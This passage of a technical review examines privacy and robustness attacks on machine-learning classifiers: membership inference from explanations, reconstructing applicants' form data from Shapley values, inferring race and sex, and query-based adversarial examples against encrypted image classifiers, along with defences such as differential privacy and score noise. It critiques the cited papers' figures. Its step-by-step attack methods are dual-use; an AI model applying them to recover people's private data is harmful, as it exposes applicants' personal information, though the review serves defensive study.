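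They claim that explanations with default settings leak up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier work had reported. They compare their attack with a version of Liu and colleagues' attack that also uses estimates of how the model's error on each image changed during training. None of the published comparisons between the two attacks yields 74.9%. The new attack had the higher true-positive rate in 14 of 21 cases, by widely varying margins. With integrated gradients on traffic signs, it found 43.5% of members, compared with 1.7% for the older attack. The older attack did better with SmoothGrad on CIFAR-100, where it found 16.3% of members and the new attack found 6.8%.

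The choice of non-members raises a more serious doubt. Usually the attacker's members and non-members come from the same source, and with that design the attack found only 0.07% to 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10. When Ben Hmida and colleagues took the shadow model's non-members from a different source, the rate rose to between 0.95% and 10.4% for the same seven methods. They argue that this is more realistic because training and test data often differ in practice. However, if the non-members in the final test differ from the members in the same way, the higher rate may partly reflect differences between the sources, which do not necessarily reveal who was in the training data.

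For explanation methods with adjustable settings, such as the number of image segments in LIME, the defence searches for settings that leak little. For the others, it caps large attributions, sets weak ones to zero and adds random noise. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that leakage fell by between 46.5% and 95%, apparently relative to the true-positive rate before the defence, although their table implies reductions of about 54% to 100%. A large relative reduction can still leave many people exposed. On CIFAR-100, the true-positive rate for Anchors, a method that looks for parts of an image sufficient to fix the prediction, fell from 43.3% to 20.0%. An attacker could still identify 200 of 1,000 members for every non-member mistaken for one.

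The reported 3.3% loss of usefulness is an average over only the eight cases out of 45 in which the defence made things worse, and the largest loss was 8.4%. The figure is also based on sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A lender that gave every applicant the explanation "your debt" would therefore score perfectly and leak nothing, whether or not the explanation was right.

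Ben Hmida and colleagues do not describe an attacker who adapts to the defence. Their search for good settings repeatedly runs one attack and keeps the settings that defeat it. An attacker who knew about the defence could apply the same caps, masks and noise to her shadow model's explanations, then train on those. She might recover some of the lost accuracy, so the reductions measure protection against an attacker who does not know about the defence.

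### A guarantee that covers every attack

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about one record, including attackers nobody has thought of yet. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and for every set S of possible models. The smaller ε and δ are, the less a single record can affect which model comes out. The standard procedure for neural networks, DP-SGD, caps the influence of each record on each training step and adds noise.

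If S contains the models for which an attacker would call a certain person a member, the definition becomes a limit on membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1, a δ of 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, the bound exceeds 100%, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing at this false-positive rate. Any protection such a model offers in practice has to be shown by experiment.

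Explanations computed from a privately trained model inherit its guarantee. Suppose a service computes its explanation g(M(D)) from the finished model and the applicant's form, without consulting the training data again. For any set T of explanations, let S be the set of models whose explanation falls in T. The explanation lies in T exactly when the model lies in S, so

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ.

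If the explainer makes random choices, as LIME does, the same argument holds for each outcome of those choices and therefore on average. This is the post-processing property. It covers any explanation method and any number of queries, so the lender doesn't have to predict which explanations attackers will exploit.

A service can also randomize the explanations without changing the model, an option that *Explanations Leak* (2026) mentions alongside private training. But each explanation then uses the private data again, so the privacy losses add up. By the simplest calculation, a hundred explanations with ε = 0.1 each have a combined guarantee of only ε = 10.

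### What private training costs

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their image classifiers with ε between 0.5 and 8. Their strongest attack then did little or no better than guessing, with a slight advantage remaining on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and, for two kinds of explanation, at ε = 2. They report that the classifiers remained accurate but did not measure the quality of the explanations.

Ben Hmida and colleagues measured a larger loss of usefulness from private training than Huang and colleagues did. With ε between 8 and 10, the loss was 10% on CIFAR-10, 8% on CIFAR-100 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The difference may arise partly because Huang and colleagues used pretrained networks, which had less left to learn from the private images. With private training, most explanations became less sensitive to small changes in the input, but integrated gradients became 24% more sensitive on CIFAR-100. Ben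 Hmida and colleagues also cite work by Patel and Shokri in which differential privacy made explanations less faithful.

Private training did not always defeat their attack. The following percentages are true-positive rates on traffic signs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Explanation | No defence | DeepLeak's defence | Private training, ε = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
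| Integrated gradients | 43.5% | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| SHAP | 28.8% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| LIME | 21.5% | 0.1% | 18.5% |
| Anchors | 80.8% | 0.0% | 67.4% |

These results are consistent with the theorem because ε = 9 is such a weak guarantee. Still, 67.4% is surprisingly high compared with the near-random results that Huang and colleagues obtained at ε = 8 with other explanations. On CIFAR-100, private training raised the rate for Anchors from 43.3% to 62.3%. An attack that detected only memorized records should not improve when training limits memorization, so these figures make it more likely that the attack partly detects where the pictures come from.

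### What the guarantee leaves out

The post-processing argument fails if the explainer uses private data again. SHAP needs reference figures, and a lender might use the average of its past borrowers. The refused applicant received a SHAP value of −5 for income. If she knows the weight of income is 0.5, she can work out that the reference income is 10 thousand above hers, or 50 thousand. If this is the exact average of 99 borrowers, she can request another explanation after one more person borrows and might find that the average is now 50.3 thousand. The new borrower's income is then 100 × 50.3 − 99 × 50, or 80 thousand, and she can calculate this no matter how privately the lender trained its model. Public or artificial reference data would avoid this.

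Shokri and colleagues also studied a method that explains a prediction by showing the training records that influenced it most. An attacker who receives such a record knows that it was in the training data. The researchers recovered almost the entire training set this way for data with many features. Members of minorities were at particular risk, because unusual records tend to have more influence.

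The definition also applies to individual records, so if a patient contributes five hospital stays to a model with ε = 1, the guarantee for the patient as a whole is closer to ε = 5. The guarantee covers only the training data. It does not stop anyone from copying the model or protect the figures a new applicant enters on a form. Her explanation depends on those figures, and someone who obtains a copy of it may be able to work them out.

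## Reconstructing a person's data from Shapley values

The refused applicant's SHAP report lists −5 for income, −5 for debt and −6 for years in the job. Anyone who knows the lender's weights and reference figures can use these values to calculate the figures on her form. This is called input reconstruction, and it works whether or not the model was trained on her data.

### Inverting a linear model

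The numbers in a SHAP report are Shapley values. In a linear model, each one is simply the change in the score when the applicant's figure xᵢ replaces the reference figure μᵢ. If feature i has weight wᵢ, its Shapley value is therefore

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

This assumes the software treats the features as independent, so that filling in her income leaves the reference figure for debt unchanged. Some versions of SHAP instead adjust the missing figures to fit the known ones. If high earners tend to owe more, her income would then also affect the Shapley value of her debt.

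Solving for the applicant's figure gives xᵢ = μᵢ + φᵢ/wᵢ. Suppose another lender also gives income a weight of 0.5, but its average applicant earns 40 thousand. If a customer's report gives her income a Shapley value of 5, she earns 40 + 5/0.5 = 50 thousand. The same calculation recovers the refused applicant's whole form from her three Shapley values: an income of 50 − 10 = 40, a debt of 10 + 5 = 15 and 5 − 3 = 2 years in the job.

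An attacker who doesn't know the weight or the average can find both with two queries. She applies to the second lender with an income of 30 and receives a Shapley value of −5, then applies with 60 and receives 10. The value rose by 15 while the income rose by 30, so the weight is 0.5. The value is zero at the average income, which is therefore 40. The same two applications reveal the weight and average for every other feature, as long as she changes every figure between them.

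She cannot recover a feature with zero weight, because its Shapley value is zero for everybody. Small weights magnify any error, because she has to divide by them. If the report rounds to one decimal place, a Shapley value can be off by up to 0.05. The recovered income can then be off by 0.1 thousand if its weight is 0.5, but by 50 thousand if its weight is 0.001.

According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi showed that exact Shapley values allow exact recovery of a person's data for linear regression. For other models, the risk in their experiments depended on both the model and the attacker's method.

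### Attacks on three companies' explanation software

Some reports include the inputs alongside the Shapley values, so there is nothing to reconstruct. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, studied reports that contain only the values. A company might send such reports to an outside firm that checks its model for bias, or a customer might post hers on social media. The attacker uses her own queries to learn how Shapley values relate to inputs, then obtains another customer's report and estimates that customer's inputs from it.

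In one version of the attack, the attacker has real records from the same population as the customer. She sends them to the service and trains a small neural network to predict the inputs from the Shapley values. In the other, she has no such data and sends forms filled in at random. To estimate a customer's income, she finds the random forms whose Shapley values for income are closest to the customer's and averages their incomes. She gives up on a feature if its values on the chosen forms span more than 40% of its possible range.

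The second method assumes that the model is roughly a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. The Shapley value of income then depends only on income, as in the linear case, but the relationship can be a curve.

Luo and colleagues tested both versions of the attack on six real data sets, using explanation software from Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM. They ran IBM's software on their own computer. They report that 100 queries were enough for the attacker with real records to estimate the inputs with an average error of 10% of each feature's range, or 10 thousand for incomes between 0 and 100 thousand. The attacker without data recovered at least 30% of the features, with an average error of 14%. In their detailed results for 100 queries, the share of features recovered ranged from 28% to 95%, depending on the data and the model.

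The share of features recovered is easy to misread because it counts every feature the attacker estimated, however inaccurately. The following shares are for bank customers' records and 1,000 random queries.

| Model | IBM | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 88% | 93% | 98% |
| Support-vector machine | 47% | 46% | 65% |
| Random forest | 41% | 42% | 49% |
| Boosted trees | 34% | 34% | 60% |

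Neural networks were the most vulnerable to reconstruction because their outputs often change almost linearly with the important features. Trees reveal less. For example, the earlier loan tree splits income only at 60, so incomes of 20 and 50 give the same Shapley values and an attacker can't tell them apart.

To judge how much the explanations revealed, Luo and colleagues compared the attack with random guesses drawn from the population. For a neural network on the census data, the average error was 0.077 of the range with Shapley values and 0.193 with random guesses. An attacker without an explanation would do better to guess the median every time, but this can at most halve the error of random guessing, to 0.097, so the attack with Shapley values is still more accurate. Luo and colleagues did not test an attacker who sees only the prediction, so it remains unknown how much the Shapley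 values reveal beyond what the prediction already does.

The same attack on LIME explanations had an error of 0.188, which may be no better than guessing the median. The loan formula suggests why, since LIME would return the weights 0.5, −1 and 2 for every applicant, revealing the model but nothing about the person.

The features that mattered most to the model were generally the most exposed. In artificial data with three informative features and nine of noise, the reconstruction errors were 0.04 to 0.06 for the informative features and 0.12 to 0.13 for the others. In the credit card data, the error was 0.05 for a feature that strongly influenced the output and 0.28 for one that hardly mattered. A useful explanation has to vary with the important features, and an attacker can exploit that variation.

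These results apply to the companies' software as it was in 2022. Oksuz and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026 and found only four that reconstruct inputs or hidden attributes from explanations. The study described here is the only one of the four for which they mention commercial services. In another, Zhao and colleagues reconstructed images from heatmaps, which preserve the image's layout. Their attack also worked when the service gave no explanation, because the attacker could generate a substitute.

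### Inferring race and sex

An attacker may want only one fact about a person. If a linear model uses a yes-or-no attribute, that attribute's Shapley value can be only one of two numbers. Suppose the loan formula added 0.2 points for married applicants and 60% of the reference group were married. Marriage would have a Shapley value of 0.08 for a married applicant and −0.12 for an unmarried one. The sign alone would reveal whether the applicant is married, even though marriage barely affects the score.

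Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tested this kind of inference on neural networks, with four data sets and four attribution methods. Their attacker has records of people whose race and sex she knows, and trains a second model to predict these attributes from the explanations. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of people the attacker flags who have the attribute) with recall (the share of people with the attribute whom she flags).

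When race was an input to the model, the attack on the COMPAS criminal records had an F1 score of 0.95 to 1.00, depending on the explanation method. An attack that used only the predictions scored 0.69, so the explanations leaked a lot of information.

Duddu and Boutet then removed race and sex from the inputs, but the attacker could still infer them from related features. They conclude that explanations still leak more information than predictions do, but their figures hardly support this. The table compares F1 scores for integrated gradients with scores for predictions, which they took from an earlier study with the same set-up.

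| Data | Race, from explanation | Race, from prediction | Sex, from explanation | Sex, from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Law students | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Credit cards | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

On average, the explanations raised the scores by about 0.01 for race and lowered them by about 0.01 for sex. The scores also look high partly because the groups are unequal in size. About 60% of the people in the credit card data are women, so an attacker who guessed that everyone was a woman would have a precision of 0.60, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.75.

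The attack may simply exploit correlations between the removed attributes and the remaining inputs. Duddu and Boutet argue that it cannot, since the average correlation was close to zero, but positive and negative correlations cancel out in an average. The census data also include whether someone is a husband or a wife, which practically reveals their sex. Removing an attribute from the inputs therefore does not keep it secret, but in these tests the predictions revealed it about as well as the explanations did.

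### Rounding, noise and shorter reports

Rounding works only if it is coarse. If the second lender rounds the Shapley value of income to the nearest 5, an attacker can still estimate the income to within 5 thousand. Luo and colleagues limited each feature to 5, 10 or 20 possible Shapley values. This weakened the attack that uses random forms but had little effect on the one that uses real records, which can draw on all the features together. With 14 features and five values each, there are still about six billion possible explanations.

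Noise is a more promising defense here than it was against model extraction, because an attacker can average out the noise in her own queries but has only one copy of a stolen report. If the noise in the Shapley value of income has a standard deviation of 5, her estimate of the income has a standard deviation of 10 thousand, however carefully she has calibrated. The service must draw the noise once and store the result, because if every copy had fresh noise, she could average that out too.

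The approximation error in ordinary SHAP software is too small to offer this protection. Under the assumption that the errors and the Shapley values follow normal distributions, Luo and colleagues derive the information that a Shapley value contains about its feature as

I = ½ log₂(σₛ²/σₑ²) bits,

where σₛ² is the variance of the reported values and σₑ² is the variance of the error. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the reported values', that leaves 3.3 bits, enough to distinguish about ten levels of income. If half the variance is noise, only half a bit remains.

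Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate noise in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They repeated the attack by Duddu and Boutet with the sensitive attributes among the inputs. Noise lowered the attack's success rate by up to 49 percentage points, to about the level of random guessing. It left the predictions unchanged and most measures of faithfulness about the same.

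That last result is questionable because noise that hides whether an attribute counted for or against someone must also make that part of the explanation unreliable. The faithfulness measures may not have been sensitive enough to detect this.

A service could also report only the most important features. Luo and colleagues found that this limits how many features an attacker can recover but does not make estimates of the reported ones much worse. On the census data, the average error was 0.091 with all the Shapley values and 0.082 with only the top 20%. If only one value is hidden, an attacker may be able to calculate it, because Shapley values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. If the refused applicant's report shows −5 for income, −5 for debt and a score 16 points below the reference score, the missing value for years in the job must be −6.

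### Protecting stored reports

The most direct defence is to store a report as securely as the form and to log who opens it, as Oksuz and colleagues recommend. Limiting queries helps little, since the attacker may need only two for a linear model and about 100 for a neural network. None of these measures protects a customer who shares her report because she thinks it is harmless. Computing the explanation under encryption would hide her figures from the server, but not from someone who obtains the decrypted report.

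### Why private training does not help

Differentially private training does not protect the applicant's form, which arrives after training. If private training changed the weight of income from 0.5 to 0.45, the attacker would learn 0.45 from the two queries, and the inversion would work as before.

Allana and colleagues tried private training with ε between 0.01 and 5. The attack's success rate fell in 44% of cases and rose in the others, roughly as expected if the training had no effect. Accuracy on the credit card data fell by as much as 37 percentage points. Training on artificial records gave similarly mixed results against the attack.

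Dropout, another common remedy for memorization, switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network relies less on individual records. Luo and colleagues found that moderate dropout improved their attacks because it made the relationship between inputs and outputs smoother.

### Privacy for the person being explained

A guarantee for the applicant would have to compare forms instead of training sets. Let E(x) be the explanation for form x, including any random noise. The guarantee would require

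Pr[E(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[E(x′) ∈ T] + δ

for every set T of explanations and any two neighbouring forms x and x′. Everything depends on which forms count as neighbours. Luo and colleagues reject differential privacy for this purpose because they take any two forms to be neighbours. With a small ε, all applicants would then receive nearly the same explanation.

A lender could define neighbours more narrowly, as two forms that differ only in income, by at most 5 thousand. With a weight of 0.5, such a difference changes the Shapley value by at most 2.5. Laplace noise with an average size of 2.5 then gives ε = 1 and δ = 0, and an attacker who inverts the noisy value is off by 5 thousand on average. For incomes 20 thousand apart, the probabilities may differ by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so an attacker can still use the explanation to tell a low income from a high one.

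This definition would not protect an applicant's sex unless it treated forms that differ only in sex as neighbours. Even then, an entry such as "wife" could reveal the applicant's sex. The lender would also have to decide whether the guarantee covers the score and repeated explanations for the same person.

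## Adversarial examples against encrypted image classifiers

Encryption hides a customer's input from the server, so the server cannot detect deliberate changes to it. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) introduces PI-Attack, which exploits this to make adversarial examples for encrypted image classifiers, and proposes a defence, also called RobPI. *Audit and Improve Robustness of Private Neural Networks on Encrypted Data* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presented an earlier version of both.

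### Searching with the decrypted scores

The attack needs only the scores, which the client decrypts anyway. Take the earlier linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5), which gives the input (1, 0.5, 1) a score of 1. An attacker who doesn't know the weights raises the first feature by 0.1, encrypts the new input, sends it and decrypts a score of 1.2. She wants a lower score, so she lowers the feature by 0.1 instead, gets 0.8 and keeps that change. Raising the second feature brings the score to 0.7, and lowering the third brings it to 0.65. Two more rounds bring it to −0.05 and flip the class. The search takes 12 queries and moves each feature by 0.3, just over 0.286, the smallest change that could flip the class.

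A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and changing one of them barely affects the classifier's scores. PI-Attack therefore adds or subtracts a wave pattern that covers the whole picture. The patterns come from the discrete cosine transform and range from broad shading to fine checks. The attack starts with the broadest patterns, where misleading changes are more common, and gradually makes its steps smaller. An older attack, SimBA-DCT, uses the same patterns but chooses them at random.

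An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "administrator" in Xue and colleagues' face-recognition example. In PI-Attack, the client follows the protocol and only chooses her input, like the loan applicant who overstated her income, although Xue and colleagues present the attack as a failure of the honest-but-curious assumption.

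The face-recognition example also doesn't explain how the classifier's result reaches the door. Only the client can decrypt the result, so an adversarial image deceives nobody else, and if the door opened based on her report, she could lie. The attack matters if she can prove which result she received, or if the same model also runs somewhere else, such as in a filter she wants to get past. An honest client can also be the victim if someone altered the picture before she encrypted it.

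### What the server can no longer check

A service that can read its inputs can filter out suspicious images. It can also compare each query with recent ones, since a search like this involves hundreds of nearly identical pictures. Encryption prevents both checks. In the toy cipher, (100, 731) and (200, 432) both encrypt the number 3, but nobody can tell that without the key.

The server could run its filter on the ciphertexts, but the result would be encrypted too. The server could still use this result without decrypting it, by multiplying the scores by an encrypted 1 for a normal image or an encrypted 0 for a suspicious one. Every prediction would then require extra computation for an encrypted filter, or for an encrypted comparison with each stored query.

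The server still sees who sends requests, when and how many, so it can limit the number it accepts from each sender. Encryption also slows the attacker down, since according to Xue and colleagues an encrypted query takes about a thousand times as long as a plain one. 300 queries take 49 minutes at the 9.87 seconds per image that Ke and colleagues achieved, and three days at the 866.5 seconds that Biswas and colleagues measured for Orion. However, a service that processes images in batches of 64 lets the attacker try 64 changes in one request.

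Defences that act during training still work when prediction is encrypted, because the owner can train the model on unencrypted adversarial examples before any customer sends a query. The 2026 paper does this for comparison, although the 2022 paper lists adversarial training among the methods that encryption rules out.

### How often PI-Attack succeeded

Xue and colleagues attacked two small networks, one that classified CIFAR-10 photographs and one that classified retinal images of people with diabetes. Each network had three convolutional blocks and two further layers, and used the square function as its activation. The researchers state a limit of 300 queries per image for targeted attacks and 100 for untargeted ones. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets.

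| Data and goal | Square Attack | SimBA-DCT | PI-Attack, constant steps | PI-Attack, shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 85.64% (100.1) | 78.28% (101.6) | 81.33% (103.4) | 94.38% (99.8) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 71.56% (301.6) | 73.98% (302.4) | 81.48% (299.4) | 94.22% (201.5) |
| Retina, untargeted | 64.32% (50.0) | 73.28% (51.8) | 84.36% (50.5) | 89.92% (50.4) |
| Retina, targeted | 64.14% (99.1) | 51.49% (101.0) | 63.28% (102.5) | 76.48% (98.5) |

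According to the abstract, PI-Attack needs three to eight times fewer queries than existing attacks. The table shows a clear saving only for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where PI-Attack reduces the number of queries from 302.4 to 201.5, a factor of 1.5. The 2022 version reported the same figures but claimed a factor of at least 2.5. The larger factors may come from comparing the queries needed to reach equal success rates, but neither paper shows the calculation.

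Several of the average query counts exceed the stated limits, and nearly all are close to 50, 100, 200 or 300, which is strange because a successful search should stop early. They may be query budgets instead. Even so, PI-Attack improved on SimBA-DCT, succeeding more often with two thirds of the budget.

Part of the gain in untargeted attacks may come from larger changes to the image. On CIFAR-10 the changes had an average Euclidean size of 3.61, compared with 2.86 for SimBA-DCT. The comparison is fairer for targeted attacks, where the sizes were almost equal at 4.87 and 4.81. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of 4.87 spread over 3,072 values is typically 0.09 per value, or about 22 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed at most 8 steps in their attacks on explanations.

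The attack probably ran on unencrypted copies of the networks. The appendix suggests settings for the BFV encryption scheme and a machine to use, but it reports no encrypted run and no running time. The lack of encryption hardly affects the success rates, because BFV is exact and an encrypted run should return the same scores. It is less certain how well the results apply to more accurate networks. With the defences below, the CIFAR-10 network was at most 74.55% accurate, while encrypted versions of ResNet-20 now exceed 92%.

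### Adding noise to the scores

RobPI adds random noise to every score before the server returns it, which is easy to do under encryption. In the toy cipher, the server adds 10 to the second part of a ciphertext to raise the hidden number by 1, without learning the number.

PI-Attack depends on comparing two scores. Let A be the true difference between them, and let each score carry its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noise in the difference then has standard deviation σ√2, and it reverses the sign of the difference with probability

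½ − ½ · erf(|A| / 2σ),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. With σ = 0.1, the noise misleads the attacker 36% of the time if the true difference is 0.05, and 8% of the time if it is 0.2. The 2022 paper omits the second ½, and its formula gives a negative probability for a difference of 0.2.

If A is the gap between the two highest class scores, the same formula gives the chance that those classes change places. Xue and colleagues found that most gaps on CIFAR-10 were larger than 0.5. At a gap of 0.5, the classes change places in only 0.02% of replies, so ordinary customers hardly notice. If an attack narrows the gap to 0.1, the wrong class comes out ahead in 24% of replies, and an attacker who needs just one wrong answer can resend the same picture until she gets it.

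They compared RobPI with Random Noise Defense (RND), which adds the noise to the input. Qin, Fan and colleagues developed RND for ordinary networks in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), along with a version that also trains the network on noisy images. RobPI has a similar option, dynamic noise training, which varies the strength of the noise from one pass through the training data to the next. The following results are for CIFAR-10.

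| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Targeted attacks stopped | Untargeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 72.86% | 39.22% | 2.03% |
| RND with noisy training | 73.71% | 56.33% | 10.39% |
| Adversarial training | 67.88% | 86.20% | 49.08% |
| RobPI | 74.10% | 88.04% | 56.17% |
| RobPI with dynamic noise training | 74.55% | 91.88% | 63.36% |

The abstract gives only the best figure, 91.88%, but untargeted attacks still succeeded on more than a third of the images. According to the abstract, RobPI also makes an attacker send over ten times as many queries, yet the average number of queries was nearly the same for every defence. For untargeted attacks it was about 200, twice the stated limit. The extra queries may explain why RND stopped only 2.03% of untargeted attacks, when 5.62% had failed against the undefended network with about 100 queries.

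Adversarial training nearly matched RobPI but lowered accuracy by more than six points. The training was also mild, since only a tenth of the training images were adversarial and all of those came from SimBA-DCT.

### Averaging the noise away

An attacker can send the same picture several times and average the replies. Averaging four replies halves the noise. For a difference of 0.05, this cuts the chance that the noise misleads her from 36% to 24%, and averaging a hundred replies cuts it to 0.02%. A service that sees its inputs could prevent this by adding the same noise every time it receives the same picture, but an encrypted service cannot detect the repeats.

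Xue and colleagues tested this attack with a fixed total of 300 queries. Averaging three replies per step reduced the share of targeted attacks that RobPI stopped on CIFAR-10 from 91.88% to 83.52%. With five replies per step, the share rose to 91.98%, because the attacker could then take only 60 steps. The protection thus depends on the query limit as well as the noise. An attacker with 1,200 queries could average four replies per step and still complete 300 steps in a little over three hours, at 9.87 seconds per query. Xue and colleagues did not test query limits this high.

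As a remedy, the paper proposes noise with a mean of 3 instead of 0. Averaging does not remove this shift, but the attacker needs only the difference between scores, which the shift does not change. If the true scores are 0.80 and 0.75, the shifted ones are 3.80 and 3.75 on average, and the difference is still 0.05. The paper's formula wrongly includes the shift in the difference.

Yet they report that the shift raised the share of targeted attacks the defence stopped from 83.52% to 90.74%, and the share of untargeted attacks from 54.76% to 64.19%. Accuracy stayed at about 74.5%, as expected if every class received the same shift. If the defence works as they describe, the shift cannot explain the improvement. The cause might be random variation between runs, or an attack program that compared a shifted score with an unshifted one. An attacker who knew about the shift could correct that mistake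 by subtracting 3 from the shifted score.

Their other remedy, adding the noise one layer earlier, stopped 85.77% of targeted attacks but lowered accuracy to 70.83%. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) had already examined noise in the hidden layers of ordinary networks. If only weighted sums follow the noisy layer, the noise in the scores still has a mean of zero, so averaging still removes it.

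### Other ways to distort the scores

Defences of this kind have a mixed record against attackers who adapt to them. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) reports that adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 to a model's outputs weakened two query attacks without reducing accuracy. An attacker who knew the model's weights could defeat the noise by averaging a few samples. Attackers limited to queries still succeeded much less often than without the noise, even when they averaged outputs and doubled the number of steps.

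Qin and colleagues showed that the strength of RND depends on how large its noise is relative to the attacker's steps. The formula for RobPI suggests the same relationship. Larger steps usually cause larger differences in the scores, which the noise is less likely to reverse, but they also make the changes to the picture easier to see.

Recent defences distort the scores in less obvious ways. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes multiplying all the class scores by the same random positive factor, which keeps their order. An encrypted service could do this with little computation, since it needs only multiplication by a known number. But the scaling preserves ratios. If a factor of one half turns scores of 6, 4 and 2 into 3, 2 and 1, the top class's lead over the second is still half its lead over the third. With three or more classes, an attacker may be able to track that ratio instead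 of the scores.

The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) solves an optimisation problem to choose output probabilities that point the attacker in a misleading direction. The paper reports that the defence also worked against adaptive attacks. A server that has only ciphertexts would have to solve this problem under encryption, which would take far more computation than adding noise.

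Fu and Guo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, found that adaptive attackers could bypass even the best existing defence that an owner can add to a finished model. They propose a replacement and prove guarantees for it. In their tests on ImageNet, it outperformed earlier defences under the strongest adaptive attacks they tried, but these results are too recent to show whether it will withstand future attacks.

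### Returning only the predicted class

A service could instead return only the class, without scores, so the attacker could no longer see whether a small change had helped. She could still use HopSkipJump, which needs only the class. It did about as much damage as Square Attack to Rajhans and Khawarey's random forest for detecting phishing pages. But score-based attacks generally need fewer queries and succeed more often, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*.

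Finding the highest score is easy on plain numbers but harder under encryption. With ten classes, the server needs nine comparisons, which take four rounds when arranged as a knockout tournament. *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (2026) explains that designers replace ReLU with polynomials to avoid comparisons. Returning only the class makes some comparisons necessary again. The server must approximate each one with a high-degree polynomial or switch to a scheme with table lookups, such as TFHE.

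Nine comparisons add little work to a large network with hundreds of thousands of activations, but they could be the hardest part of the computation in a shallow network whose only activation function is squaring. Customers would also lose useful information, since a doctor may treat a diagnosis that scores just above the next most likely one differently from one that scores far above it.

### What polynomial activations do to small changes

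Xue and colleagues explain the poor results of RND by saying that polynomial activations such as the square shrink noise added to the input. This is only partly true. If a small change δ reaches a unit whose input is x, the output changes by

(x + δ)² − x² = 2xδ + δ².

The square activation shrinks a change of 0.01 to 0.0021 at x = 0.1 and enlarges it to 0.0601 at x = 3. Small changes shrink when x is between −½ and ½ and grow outside that range. ReLU either passes a change on at full size or blocks it. The 2022 paper says that the shrinking is strongest for noise below 1. That would be right if only the noise δ were squared, but the output changes by 2xδ + δ², and the 2xδ term is usually larger.

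Other polynomials behave differently. The activation that Elkhatib and colleagues obtained for CIFAR-10, 0.2339x² + 1.1185x − 0.0533, multiplies a small change in its input by 1.12 at x = 0, by 2.5 at x = 3, and by zero at about x = −2.4. Whether a network dampens an attack therefore depends on the particular polynomial and the inputs it receives, as well as on the weights between the activations.

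The 2022 paper claims that encryption-friendly networks resist existing attacks better than ordinary networks do. It reports that targeted SimBA-DCT attacks have a success rate about 80% lower on encryption-friendly networks. But its results table lists a SimBA-DCT success rate of 73.98% on such a network. If that were 80% lower than the rate on an ordinary network, the ordinary rate would be above 100%, so the two figures cannot describe the same test.

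An attacker may also be able to exploit the fact that a polynomial approximates ReLU only over a limited range. In the encrypted classifier that *Pacifo* (2026) describes, this range is only −1 to 1. In a deep network, later layers can amplify the errors outside it, and *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) notes that the outputs of polynomial activations have no upper limit. The attacker could look for images that push intermediate values out of range, so that the encrypted network misclassifies them even though the original ReLU network classifies them correctly.

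*Stabilizing Inputs to Approximated Nonlinear Functions for Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (AboulAtta, Ossadnik and Ahmadi, 2019) reduces this risk on ordinary data by rescaling the network's inner values into the range where the polynomial is accurate. At inference, the scaling uses average minimum and maximum values from training, so an unusual image can still push values outside that range. *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* chooses polynomials that preserve the predicted class on a set of calibration images, but an attacker's image may not resemble any of them.

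Even without an attacker, small errors inside a network can add up to a wrong class. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks with (Low-Precision) Polynomial Approximations*, replaced ReLU with polynomials in a ResNet-20 that was 91.56% accurate on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 91.52% when the error at each activation was at most 1/4096 of its input, 89.69% at 1/512 and 65.70% at 1/256. Less precise polynomials need less computation, so a service has a reason to operate close to this drop. Stronger penalties on large weights, which can help to stabilise explanations, made the loss of accuracy worse. At the lowest precision, accuracy was 86.84% without a penalty and 12.07% with the strongest one.

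These results concern accuracy rather than adversarial robustness, because the errors were not chosen to mislead the network. The closest independent measurement under attack comes from Sarkar, Kundu and Beerel (2024), in *Linearizing Models for Efficient yet Robust Private Inference*. They made networks more efficient for private prediction by removing most of the ReLUs and passing those values on unchanged, rather than replacing the ReLUs with polynomials. They then attacked the networks with seven-step PGD.

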